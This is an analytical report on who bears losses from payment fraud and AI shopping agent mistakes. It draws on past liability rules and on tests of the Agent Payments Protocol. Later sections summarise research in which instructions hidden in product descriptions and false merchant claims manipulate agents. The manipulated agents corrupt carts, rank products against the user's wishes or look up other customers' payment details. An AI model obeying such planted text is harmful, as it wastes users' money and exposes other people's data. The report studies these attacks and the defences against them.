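Another approach lets users choose their protection. *Uniformity and Diversity* argues that people may prefer a short menu of payment methods, each with its own rules about risk, because choosing from a menu is easier than negotiating. A user might pay for flights with a credit card, which has strong protection, and pay small regular bills with a cheaper method.

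However, an AI agent may make this choice itself. Suppose a shop offers 0.5% off a $200 purchase to customers who pay in stablecoins, which have no chargeback. An agent looking for the lowest price would choose stablecoins and save its user $1, but at the 1% error rate from the earlier example, the user would also bear an expected loss of $2.

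## What happened when payment loss rules changed before

In theory, a company that has to pay for fraud will spend money to prevent it. Several past changes in payment rules show how far this is true in practice. None was a controlled experiment. The rule usually changed for a whole country or industry at once, while criminals' methods and technology were also changing, so each result has other possible explanations.

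### Disputed cash machine withdrawals

As cash machines spread, customers in the United States and Britain reported "phantom withdrawals", which appeared on their statements but which they denied making. In the United States the bank had to prove that the customer had authorised the withdrawal, and *Judd v. Citibank* had shown that a computer printout might not be enough. British courts demanded much less of the banks, so the customer in effect had to prove that the machine was wrong without being able to inspect it.

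Many US banks installed video cameras in their cash machines, which gave them evidence for later disputes. British banks had less reason to look for faults. *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, computer scientist Ross Anderson's 1993 survey of failures in retail banking systems, found that most frauds came from bad implementation and poor management rather than code-breaking or other technical attacks.

*Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (Anderson, 2015) gives examples of the banks' design mistakes. Some banks wrote the encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account number. A thief could then put a victim's account number on his own card and withdraw the victim's money with his own PIN. Cash machines also printed the full account number on receipts, which helped thieves who had watched a customer type the PIN. Banks could have corrected both mistakes, but even a careful customer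 could do little about how a bank encoded its cards.

Two thousand people sued 13 British banks for £2 million in refunds. The banks eventually admitted that about one in 34,000 cash machine transactions went wrong, or roughly 30,000 of the billion made in the country each year. Some disputes led to criminal charges. A taxi driver in Great Yarmouth faced trial for stealing £50 from a colleague after a phantom withdrawal from her account. The bank insisted that its systems were secure but backed down when the defence demanded the evidence, and the case collapsed.

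In a later paper, from 2001, Ross Anderson argued that US banks had spent less on security than European banks, but more effectively, and had suffered less fraud. If so, the burden of proof affected how banks spent their security budgets more than how much they spent, because a bank that can blame the customer doesn't need to find out what went wrong.

This evidence is suggestive but not strong. American and British banks differed in many ways besides the burden of proof, and cameras also deter robbers. Anderson was an expert witness in the lawsuit against the 13 banks, so he saw many of the worst disputes.

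### Chip cards in the United States

Before October 2015, the issuer normally bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit card in a US shop. The card networks then moved that loss to the merchant if the card had a chip and the merchant had no terminal that could read it. The issuer still bore the loss if both it and the merchant had adopted chips, or if neither had. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas explain that the networks used this liability shift instead of ordering anyone to adopt the technology.

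Merchants installed chip terminals, and the share of in-person credit card payments in which a chip terminal read a chip card rose from less than 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. Ordinary debit cards saw a similar rise. The networks had announced the liability shift three or four years in advance, yet few shops were taking chip payments when it took effect. The prospect of paying for fraud therefore probably mattered more to merchants than the appeal of the technology, although the rise also depended on issuers sending out new cards.

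The effect on fraud was much weaker. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed, part of the US central banking system, calculated fraud rates for non-prepaid debit cards. In the table, the large networks are Visa, Mastercard and Discover, and the PIN networks are smaller ones, such as STAR and PULSE, that traditionally ask for a PIN.

| Fraud per $100 of in-person spending | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
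| Counterfeit cards, large networks | 9.0 cents | 9.1 cents |
| Counterfeit cards, PIN networks | 3.2 cents | 1.7 cents |
| Lost or stolen cards, large networks | 1.6 cents | 4.5 cents |
| Lost or stolen cards, PIN networks | 1.1 cents | 1.6 cents |

Counterfeit fraud on the large networks fell to 6.6 cents in 2017 and then rose again. In Australia and France it was about 0.1 cents in 2021. One likely reason for the difference is that US cards kept their magnetic stripes. A criminal could copy the stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and a modern terminal might read the stripe instead. Petrol stations also had until October 2020 to install chip terminals, but that delay can't be the whole explanation because the US rate was still high in 2021.

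Most other countries combined the chip with a PIN, which makes a stolen card much less useful. The large US networks asked for a signature instead and dropped even that requirement in 2018. The liability shift encouraged PINs on some networks but not others. Visa's version covered only counterfeit cards. Mastercard and Discover also made merchants pay for fraud with a lost or stolen chip-and-PIN card if their terminals could not handle that type of card.

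The rule did more to move losses than to reduce them. By 2021, in-person debit card fraud on the large networks was costing merchants 7.9 cents per $100, issuers 4.3 cents and cardholders 2.5 cents. Cardholders' losses had grown even though no rule on their liability had changed. Hayashi suggests that issuers may have become stricter about refunds or cardholders slower to report fraud, but the cause is unknown.

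Online fraud surged in many countries after they adopted chip cards, because criminals who could no longer copy cards used stolen card numbers on websites instead. In *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration to Chip Cards*, Hayashi (2025) reports that the United States had no such surge. On the large networks, online debit card fraud rose from 14.3 cents per $100 in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, before chips could have had much effect. It rose by less than 2 cents over the next two years. Criminals may have had little reason to move online while counterfeit cards still worked in shops, and US companies already had fairly good tools against online fraud.

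Online spending grew so quickly that fraud losses rose sharply even though the fraud rate was fairly steady. Online debit card spending on the large networks rose from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021, while merchants' fraud losses rose from 10.0 to 13.4 cents per $100. If those rates applied to all the spending, merchants' annual losses grew from about $360 million to $2.4 billion. These totals are rough because the fraud data come from large issuers and exclude credit cards.

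Merchants could have moved much of that loss to issuers by using 3-D Secure, but relatively few US merchants adopted it. A merchant may reasonably accept some fraud if an extra check would lose it more profit from abandoned sales than it would save in fraud. Making a company liable gives it a reason to compare those costs, but it may still decide not to add the check.

### Strong customer authentication in the European Union

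EU law gives banks a direct financial reason to use strong customer authentication, because a bank that skips it generally bears the loss from an unauthorised payment. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) published the latest fraud figures in December 2025 in their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. The figures cover the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

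For card payments within the EEA in 2024, the fraud rate was twice as high without strong authentication as with it. When the merchant's bank was outside the EEA, where the law may not require strong authentication, the fraud rate by value was three times as high without it. These differences are more impressive because banks are supposed to skip authentication mainly when a payment looks safe, so one would expect less fraud among those payments.

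Still, the two groups contain different kinds of payment. Online card payments have 13 times the fraud rate of in-person ones, so a difference in the share of online payments could explain some of the gap. The figures also begin in 2022, when strong authentication was already in use, so they don't measure fraud before the rule.

Bank transfers show the opposite pattern, with more fraud among payments that passed strong authentication. One likely reason is that banks tend to skip this check for transfers between a customer's own accounts and for secure corporate payments, which are unattractive to criminals. The EBA and ECB do not conclude that the check is useless. But it often fails to stop fraud in which criminals manipulate people into paying, because someone who has been deceived will usually pass every identity check. Such fraud made up 74% of the value of fraudulent transfers in 2024,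 up from 65% a year earlier. An AI agent that is about to make a mistake may also pass every identity check.

Users' share of fraud losses depended heavily on the payment method. They bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024, but about 85% of the €2.2 billion lost through bank transfers. The EBA and ECB suspect that narrow national interpretations of "authorisation" and "gross negligence" are partly responsible. They acknowledge that authentication does not automatically prove authorisation, but a bank that treats every authenticated payment as authorised will refuse most refunds. A user whose agent paid with valid credentials could face the same refusal.

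The results also vary widely between countries with the same basic rules. Banks and other payment firms bore more than 80% of card fraud losses in Ireland, while users bore more than 70% in Slovakia, Slovenia, Hungary and Lithuania. Comparing these countries would prove little about whether banks that bear more of the losses prevent more fraud, because some countries had very few cases and payment firms may have reported losses differently.

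Merchants collect some online card payments under a mandate the user approved earlier, a method that might suit an agent provider. The fraud rate for these payments was between 0.12% and 0.15% in 2024, compared with 0.09% for all online card payments. For online card payments to businesses on a user's trusted list, the rate was between 0.02% and 0.03%. People probably put only familiar businesses on such lists, so an agent limited to them would be safer partly because it could buy from fewer shops.

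### Refunds for scam victims in the United Kingdom

Since 7 October 2024, a UK rule has required payment firms to refund scam victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost equally. The sending firm can deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was not cautious enough, but neither exception applies when the customer's vulnerability contributed to the loss.

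Many large banks had already refunded victims under a voluntary code. In 2023, its members refunded 68% of their customers' losses, while most other firms refunded far less. Receiving firms generally paid nothing, even if a criminal had opened an account with them. The new rule therefore changed incentives most for firms outside the code and for every firm that received stolen money.

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced the rule, commissioned a study of the rule's first year. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) compared scams from April to December 2023 with scams after the rule began. The study covers Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant bank transfers.

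| Measure | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | about 39,600 | about 34,700 |
| Share of scam losses refunded | 54% | 65% |

After allowing for seasonal changes, total losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Firms paid the same amount in refunds because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss.

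The PSR (2026) publishes a higher refund rate of 88%, or £316 million over the first 18 months. That figure excludes claims that firms judged to be outside the rule, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, while the 65% includes many of them. The 65% is therefore a better measure of how much scam victims lose overall, though the 88% would matter more to a victim choosing a bank.

#### Whether the rule caused the fall

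Fraud fell most at the firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size, and so had the most to lose. The five firms with the highest rates cut them by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some not at all. In interviews, firms outside the voluntary code described large new investments. At one of them, the prospect of paying refunds led the chief executive to order a review. The firm then built new fraud detection models, began to hold risky payments and monitored incoming money more closely. Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

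Other explanations are possible. Firms with unusually high fraud in 2023 might have improved anyway, since a more ordinary year often follows a very bad one. Before the rule began, losses in the first half of 2024 were already 18% lower than a year earlier, according to Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR*. But the PSR had published the final rule in December 2023, so firms may have been preparing for it. Every firm came under the rule at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group. Given the interviews, the rule probably caused part of the fall, though how much is unknown.

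Some criminals also seem to have moved to payments that the rule does not cover. Losses from scams that sent money abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which left a measured benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics added to this an estimated £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported and subtracted the whole £39 million increase in scams abroad. The result ranged from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. This may be too pessimistic, because scams might have grown without the rule.

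#### Careless customers and false claims

Under the rule, firms rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of caution. They rejected 0.2% of claims by number, and 0.5% by value, because the customer had invented the scam. Before the rule began, it was reasonable to worry that refunds would make customers careless or encourage them to lie.

These figures are reassuring but probably too low. Firms told Frontier Economics that the caution standard was hard to apply, and a few suspected more false claims than they could prove. More importantly, only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025. A refund right can't make people careless if they don't know about it, so the first year was a weak test of moral hazard.

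The figures also measure false claims as a share of *claims*, while the earlier example of an AI agent supposed that users falsely disputed 0.5% of all *payments*, which would be a far larger problem. But inventing a scam takes some effort, since the customer needs a story about a criminal and may have to agree to a police report. A user can falsely dispute an agent's purchase of a $380 ticket just by denying that they asked for it. The British results therefore don't show that false claims about AI agents would be rare.

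### Who would control the security of an AI agent

In all of these episodes, the party that became liable controlled an important security measure. An AI agent from an outside company at least partly separates liability from that control.

| Rule | Who had to pay | What that party controlled | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cash machines | The bank | Its machines and records | A log of the user's request, which the agent provider keeps |
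| US chip cards | A merchant without a chip terminal | Its terminal | A check of the user's limit at checkout, which needs both provider and merchant |
| EU strong authentication | A bank that skips the check | Whether to require the check | A request for the user's approval, which the bank can still make |
| UK scam refunds | The sending and receiving banks | Payment holds, monitoring and accounts | The same controls, which the banks still have |

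The British evidence is most useful for case B, in which a hijacked agent pays a stranger, because payment holds and account checks can work whether the criminal has deceived a person or an agent. The warnings that many firms added to their payment screens would work less well, because an agent might click through them without its user ever seeing them.

The same controls would do little about the $900 ticket in case A, because a bank that doesn't know about the $400 limit can't tell that the ticket exceeds it. If the bank has to pay anyway, it may block the agent. Some British firms similarly warned that scam refunds might lead banks to stop serving riskier customers.

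A liability shift like the one for chip cards might work better. A card network could make the agent provider pay if it failed to send the user's spending limit with the order, and make the merchant pay if it received the limit and ignored it. Each would then be liable for a failure it could prevent. The American experience suggests that such a rule would also have to deal with older ways of paying, because criminals there kept using the magnetic stripe after chips arrived. Similarly, an agent that can't meet a network's new conditions can still type a card number into an ordinary checkout page.

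British banks also complained that they were paying for scams that began elsewhere. Fraud that began on online platforms accounted for 69% of UK cases and 30% of the money lost, but the refund rule requires nothing from the platforms. An agent provider would be in much the same position as the platforms if only banks had to refund its mistakes. The British rule seems to have improved security at the firms that had to pay, but that is no reason to expect the same from a company that doesn't have to.

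## Tests of buying agents and of signed records of consent

It matters more who bears the loss if AI agents often make mistakes, and disputes are easier to settle if someone can prove what the user asked for. Since 2025, researchers have tested shopping agents in simulated markets, on manipulative web pages and inside payment systems that use signed mandates. Most of the agents were easy to influence, though several developers of the underlying models have since released newer ones.

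### Bad choices that break no instruction

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which AI agents shop for customers and deal with businesses. When the agents had to choose a Mexican restaurant or a contractor, all the models tested were biased towards the first proposal they received.

An agent with that bias might accept a refundable $390 flight because that airline replied first, without considering one at $300. The user is $90 worse off but has no good claim against the bank, because the agent did what the user asked.

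Other tests use dark patterns, which are page designs that trick people into doing something that benefits the site's owner. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) gives the example of a shop that adds an extra service to the customer's cart in the hope that nobody notices at checkout. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested such designs on leading agents of the time in 700 tasks, 100 of them from real websites. The designs steered agents to the intended outcome in more than 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people.

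The 70% covers some designs that led to unexpected spending and others that led only to unwanted notifications or the disclosure of private data, so it does not measure how often money was lost. The comparison with people is more useful. Many users who would have removed a $15 insurance policy from their own cart will pay for it when an agent shops for them. A chargeback then rightly puts the loss on the shop, because the shop designed the page and could have avoided the problem at almost no cost.

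### How the Agent Payments Protocol records consent

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for signed mandates, in September 2025. The first version had three mandates: an intent mandate that recorded the user's goal, a cart mandate that recorded the goods and the price, and a payment mandate that authorised the payment.

In April 2026, version 0.2 added support for purchases made while the user is away (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the Mandate*) and rearranged the mandates into two types. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how much it pays, to whom and with which card or account. Either can be "open", containing only the user's limits, or "closed", covering one particular purchase.

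If the user is present, the airline signs an offer, the agent copies the details into closed mandates, and the user approves them on what AP2 calls a trusted surface. This is a screen that ordinary code controls, so the AI model cannot change what it displays.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a longer process for a user who is away. For the refundable flight under $400, it would work like this:

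1. The agent drafts open mandates that contain the user's limits, such as a maximum of $400, and that only this agent's cryptographic key can use.
2. The trusted surface shows the limits to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint, for example. The surface then signs the mandates.
3. The user leaves. The agent finds a ticket, and the airline signs an offer for it.
4. The agent fills in closed mandates for that ticket and signs them with its own key.
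5. A credential provider, such as the user's digital wallet, checks the payment against the limits and releases a payment token.
6. The airline checks the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks the payment mandate. Both return signed receipts.

Both closed mandates contain the same hash, a code computed from the airline's signed offer. If anyone later changes the price or product in the offer, its hash will no longer match the one in the mandates.

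In a dispute, a bank that has all the documents can check that the signatures are genuine, that both mandates refer to the same offer, and that the purchase stayed within the limits. But the bank may not have them all, because the card network or the wallet can supply the payment mandate, while the checkout mandate comes from the agent or the merchant. AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, says an automatic way to fetch the checkout mandate would be very useful, but does not yet define one. It also does not specify how long anyone must keep these records.

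The division between the two mandates protects the user's privacy, but it also means that the airline does not normally receive the $400 limit, which is in the payment mandate. Under US credit card law, the user has a better argument against the $900 charge if the airline knew about the limit. The airline's payment processor does check the limit, so the user might argue that the airline should have known what its processor knew.

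*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes a related Mastercard system, Verifiable Intent, as proof, produced after a purchase, of what the user authorised. The paper classes it as help with disputes rather than a way to prevent bad payments. On that description, it could show that the user in case A had set a $400 limit, but only after the airline had received the $900.

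### Valid signatures on a manipulated choice

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested whether an outsider could manipulate an agent that used AP2. They built a working version of the user-present process on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes.

In ten ordinary trials, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. The researchers then hid instructions in one product's description, and the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six of those, the ranking clearly conflicted with what the user wanted, such as a preferred brand. In ten further trials, a malicious user asked for other customers' data, and the agent revealed some in two of them.

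The signatures stayed valid throughout, because the manipulation happened before anyone signed. A bank that checked the mandates would have found nothing wrong.

These results are good evidence that a signature does not detect manipulation, but weaker evidence about unwanted purchases, because Debi and colleagues measured which product the agent ranked first. A user who was present would still have had to approve the cart. The samples are also very small. Two leaks in ten trials are compatible with a true leak rate from about 6% to 51%.

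In September 2026, Louck and colleagues inspected signed carts produced by the sample software that comes with AP2 version 0.2, running on its default model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Instructions in a merchant's text corrupted the cart in 56% of 50 trials, for example by adding an item or changing a price. In another 50 trials, similar instructions made the agent look up a different customer's payment methods 90% of the time. The lookup revealed a label such as the card brand and last four digits, not a full card number.

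They also tried a false claim, with no instruction, that made the more expensive of two suitable products look like the better choice. The table shows how often the claim changed the agent's recommendation.

| Model | Share of trials in which the false claim worked | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% | 63–81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% | 56–76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 51–72% |
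| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% | 32–51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% | 16–33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% | 0.2–6.5% |

Newer and more expensive models were not reliably safer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than the older model it replaces. Claude Opus 5 usually checked the claim with the merchant, refused to recommend the unfamiliar product or suggested a third one, so training can evidently produce an agent that resists. Louck and colleagues tested models that were recent at the time, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all since released stronger ones, to which the results may not apply.

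Google's consumer assistant, a finished product, also showed the weakness. It rejected a false claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted the claim into the chat, but followed the same claim in all 12 trials when it read it on a web page. It never made that mistake on a page without the claim.

False claims also worked on some models that usually ignored planted commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a planted command in 7 of 90 trials but acted on a false claim in 9 of 32, although the two sets of tasks differed. A user has a weaker legal case for a refund when the agent acted on a merchant's false claim than when it followed a planted command. As developers train models to ignore such commands, users may therefore bear a larger share of the remaining losses.

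### The designers' answer

AP2's designers assume that preventing such manipulation is "infeasible" and treat every AI agent as a potential attacker. They rely instead on limits set by the user, and argue that checking these limits keeps the worst possible loss "strictly bounded". They take this position in version 0.2, which came out after the study by Debi and colleagues, but the documentation does not mention that study.

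Louck and colleagues applied two of AP2's limits to purchases that attackers had corrupted. A list of allowed payees stopped all 634 payments that would have gone to the wrong merchant. A maximum equal to the displayed price stopped all 534 inflated charges, but that maximum stopped none of the 597 purchases with an unwanted extra, because the total had not changed. AP2 also lets users specify exactly which items the agent may buy, which should catch an extra that appears as a separate item. However, a user who wants "a flight under $400" can't list acceptable tickets in advance.

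The sample agent for purchases made while the user is present sets no limits, and AP2's software treats an empty list of limits as satisfied. A developer who copies this sample will therefore get valid signatures that provide very little protection unless the user reads the approval screen carefully. The sample agent for purchases made while the user is away does limit payees and amounts.

The agent can still make a bad choice within the limits. Louck and colleagues propose that the agent ask the user before buying anything more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request. In their tests, this rule flagged all 68 manipulated purchases, but it also interrupted 16 of 24 honest requests for a more expensive product. The other eight stated a budget, which the rule accepts as permission to spend that much. A user with a $400 budget would therefore probably get no warning if a false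 claim led the agent to buy a $390 ticket instead of a $300 one.

Louck and colleagues told the company behind the protocol about the leak of other customers' payment details. The company accepted the report as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer, but the attack still worked when the researchers wrote their paper. At that time, the company was still reviewing their findings on false claims.

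The problem of valid mandates for unwanted purchases extends beyond these attacks. Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats to AP2, eight of them serious, and also concluded that valid signatures don't show that a purchase reflects the user's intent. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found a similar problem in agent payments over blockchains, where a payment can be properly authorised and still misuse the user's money.

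### The four cases with a signed mandate

Now suppose that every company in the four cases uses AP2 correctly, except where the table notes a failure.

| Case | What the record would contain | Does it settle what happened? |
|---|---|---|
| A: $900 non-refundable ticket, user away | A $400 limit and a $900 payment | Yes. The agent exceeded the limit, and someone failed to check it |
| A: the same ticket, user present | The user's approval of the $900 ticket | Mostly, against the user |
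| A non-refundable ticket for $390, user away | A payment within the limit | No, because AP2 has no standard refund condition |
| B: hijacked agent pays a stranger | A payment to the stranger, and any list of allowed payees | Only if the user limited the payees |
| C: theft from the agent provider | No mandate for the thief's purchase | Usually, for the user, unless the thief could also sign mandates |
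| D: user denies ordering a $380 ticket | The user's approval of the ticket, or of limits that cover it | Usually, against the user |

AP2 should prevent case A when the user is away, because the wallet must refuse to release a token for $900. If the payment goes through anyway, the record shows which company should have stopped it. This is a large improvement on a password or a stored card. However, proof of the limit does not guarantee a refund under US law, because the bank could argue that the user furnished the means to pay.

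The $390 ticket is a harder case because AP2 has standard conditions for the merchant, the items, the amount, the payee and several other matters, but not for refunds. Developers can add new conditions, and a merchant that doesn't recognise one must refuse the order or bring the user back to approve it. If nobody has added a refund condition, the user's request for a refundable ticket never enters the mandate. The record may then harm an honest user, who appears to have cared only about the price.

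The airline's signed offer could show that it sold the ticket as non-refundable. One of AP2's examples includes a shop's returns policy in the offer. But nobody disputes what the airline sold, and the offer doesn't prove what the user told the agent.

In case B, a list of approved payees would block payment to the stranger. Without one, an attacker registered as a merchant can collect any amount up to the limit, and the mandate does not record the planted instructions. The bank then has records that support its side, while the user has to find the web page that misled the agent.

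Case C depends on what the thief took. AP2 ties each payment token to a single purchase, so a stolen token is of little use for anything else. If the thief steals an ordinary card number and spends it in another shop, the lack of any mandate supports the user's side of the dispute. The worst case would be the theft of a key that signs mandates for users, because the thief could then create false records of their consent.

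Signed mandates are most useful in case D. If the user's phone signed an approval of the $380 ticket after a face scan, a later denial is hard to believe. Approval of the limits alone is weaker evidence, since it shows that the user wanted the agent to buy something of this kind, but not necessarily this ticket.

### When the agent provider signs and keeps the record

AP2 allows two kinds of signature for the user's approval. One is made with a credential that an outside organisation issued to the user, such as a digital payment card on a phone. In the other, the agent provider shows the user the screen, collects the approval and signs with its own key, so merchants and wallets have to trust the provider.

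The second method is simpler to set up, but it relies on evidence from a provider that has a stake in the dispute. If the agent buys the wrong ticket, the provider may owe the user money, and the main evidence against the user is a document that the provider drafted, displayed and signed. AP2 requires the provider to keep its signing key away from the AI agent. That rule protects against a hijacked agent, but not against a badly designed screen or a provider that wants to avoid paying.

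Even an honest signature proves only that nobody has altered the document since someone signed it. AP2 also treats verified mandates as evidence of what the user "saw", which is true only if the screen displayed the mandate accurately. Aviv and colleagues list accurate display as a security requirement that can fail. If the agent misread "$400" as "$4,000" when drafting the limits, and the user tapped "approve" without noticing the extra zero, the record would be valid, but the user's real instruction would appear only in the conversation with the agent.

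A signed record can prove that a user gave an agent a mandate. It does not answer a complaint that the agent behaved badly within its limits, because the user isn't denying the mandate. People who promote these systems still often describe the record as settling the dispute. Acharya (2025), in *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, proposes storing proof of each user's permission on a blockchain, so that neither the user nor the agent can later deny that a payment was authorised, but accepts that an agent can behave badly within its limits.

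Merchants and payment companies have an interest in strong records too. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online orders that works with AP2, describes the checkout mandate as proof that "protects business". PayPal expects mandates to give merchants "stronger dispute protection", and suggests sending mandate data to issuers through existing card messages. Issuers would make better decisions with that data only if they also had the user's account of what happened.

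British courts long accepted what banks said about their cash machines. A court could avoid repeating that mistake by treating the mandate as strong evidence that the user approved the specific limits it contains, and then asking separately who drafted those limits and what the user had said. The EU and UK rules on proof already allow this.

A record from someone other than the provider would help. *Get In, Decide, Prove* points out that when a shop has not adopted AP2, the only evidence of the terms it displayed may be the agent's own record. An offer signed by the airline and a copy of the user's limits held by the wallet are much better evidence, because neither depends on the provider's honesty. They still leave out the conversation, which only the user and the provider have.

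### From test rates to real losses

The 73% figure measures how often a false claim works when an agent reads one, not how often agents waste money across all purchases. To estimate losses, we would also need to know how many real listings contain such claims and how much each successful claim costs the buyer. If one listing in 1,000 contained a claim that worked 73% of the time and cost the buyer an extra $30 when it did, the average loss would be about two cents per purchase. If one listing in ten did, it would be about $2.20. None of these studies measures which estimate is closer to the truth.

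The attackers in the tests also had advantages that real attackers might lack. Louck and colleagues rewrote their attacks until they worked well, which raised the success rate for looking up another customer's payment methods from 32% to 90% with the same model. They tested sample software without the extra defences that a commercial service might add. According to Aviv and colleagues, who had to build their own AP2 service, there was no complete public one to test. A real merchant that cheats customers also risks chargebacks and removal from the card networks.

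But real attackers can rewrite their text too, and an attacker who finds a sentence that works can use it on everyone whose agent runs on the same model. Many victims would never complain. Someone who pays $390 for a decent flight has no reason to suspect that a lie led the agent to reject one at $300, so counts of disputes would miss most of this loss.

Real shops also state their terms less clearly than laboratory ones. *Get In, Decide, Prove* examined four large merchants in detail, and each left either the total price or a refund term unclear. In a broader check of 330 online shops, an agent could work out the full price in advance at only 18. An agent with a $400 limit may therefore have to guess whether a purchase is within that limit, even when nobody is trying to deceive it.

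These tests are least informative about the ordinary mistake in case A, where an agent ignores its instructions. Louck and colleagues ran trials without any false claim, including 30 on each of two other shopping systems, and the agents never chose the wrong product. But picking the cheaper of two products is much easier than booking a trip, and 30 trials without a mistake are compatible with a true error rate as high as about one in ten. The earlier economic example assumed that 1% of an agent's payments go wrong. Testing that assumption would take thousands of ordinary purchases, and agent providers are best placed to count them.

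## What banks and AI companies have done about the risk

Large US banks acted before they had good figures on how often AI agents waste their users' money. In October 2026 they began blocking outside agents from customers' accounts, and in November several rewrote their terms to make customers responsible for any agent that gains access. Companies that offer agents have mostly relied on confirmation screens, which can prevent mistakes, and on contracts that limit their liability for mistakes that still happen.

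### The blocks of October 2026

CBS News reported in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) that big banks had found AI agents they had never vetted inside online accounts, often because customers had shared their usernames and passwords in breach of the bank's terms.

The banks had started blocking agents about a week before that news broke. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and the broker Charles Schwab had all restricted outside agents since mid-October. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) and *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (Dunya News, 2026) report the reasons that several of them gave.

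| Company | Restriction | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No outside agents until its own protective tools are ready | "Rogue agents", which could number in the thousands |
| Bank of America | Limits on agents' access to consumer deposits | Nobody has settled who is liable, and a person should approve money leaving an account |
| Citi | No logins or transactions by outside agents, though some open banking firms can read account data | Safeguarding accounts and information |
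| Charles Schwab | No unauthorised agents | Control over authentication and the customer's experience |

Citi's restriction covers agents that log in to the bank's own website or app. It does not stop an agent from typing a card number into an airline's checkout page, so it would not have prevented the $900 ticket purchase in case A if the user paid by card.

The banks may have blocked few agents. Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, gets a daily count of blocked agents and told reporters that it was "not many", because people were not yet using agents that way for their finances. A source told Dunya News that Morgan Stanley had seen no rogue agents. The news site Axios had reported that some agents acted independently of their users' instructions, but Beliūnas noted a few days later that nobody had verified the report's most alarming claims.

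A survey from Darwinium gives a higher figure for agent activity in general. Of 500 fraud, risk and security leaders, 55% had already seen legitimate agents take part in actions on customers' accounts (Digital Transactions, 2026). Darwinium works in fraud prevention, so it benefits if companies worry about agents. The 55% is also the share of leaders who had seen any such activity, so it doesn't measure how much activity there was.

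In May 2026, Robinhood launched trading by AI agents and a credit card for the agents to use, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Many banks were still debating their policies, including whether an agent may look up interest rates or fill in an application for a customer, according to American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound*.

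European banks have less freedom than US banks to refuse payment orders from outside firms. Under PSD2, a bank can refuse a licensed payment initiation service only for objective reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to its regulator. It can still refuse an unlicensed agent that logs in with a customer's password. US law puts no similar general duty on banks.

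### Liability, security or deposits

Bank of America has given the most specific explanation. It told the broadcaster CNBC that its restriction would stay in place while it worked out who is ultimately liable for payments an AI agent authorises.

This is a slightly odd reason for a US bank to give, because the bank would usually win a dispute over the $900 ticket. Under Regulation E, a customer who gives an agent a password probably bears the loss from the agent's mistakes. Dunya News reports without qualification that payments "cannot be deemed unauthorized" if the customer shared the credentials. If a bank were sure of this, it would have little reason to worry about an agent misreading its instructions.

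The law is unsettled, but a bank probably bears most of the loss when an outsider hijacks an agent or a thief steals passwords from an agent provider. The bank must also investigate complaints it expects to reject.

Security is a better reason to block shared passwords in particular. Panellists at the event American Banker covered said that banks had built their defences for humans and that the new threat is software using a customer's real credentials. A bank that lets thousands of unknown programs log in this way will find it harder to notice when one of them belongs to a thief. That harms customers who have never used an agent. The argument is much weaker against an agent with its own credentials, a spending cap and a known provider, because the bank could identify that agent and cut it off.

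Banks also have a lot to lose from agents that work correctly. US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of the investment company Apollo that compares the 0.1% average interest rate on US checking accounts with the 3.3% to 5% an agent could find elsewhere. A household with $10,000 in checking would earn $10 a year at the average rate and at least $330 if an agent moved the money.

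JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, equal to 16% of their liabilities. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

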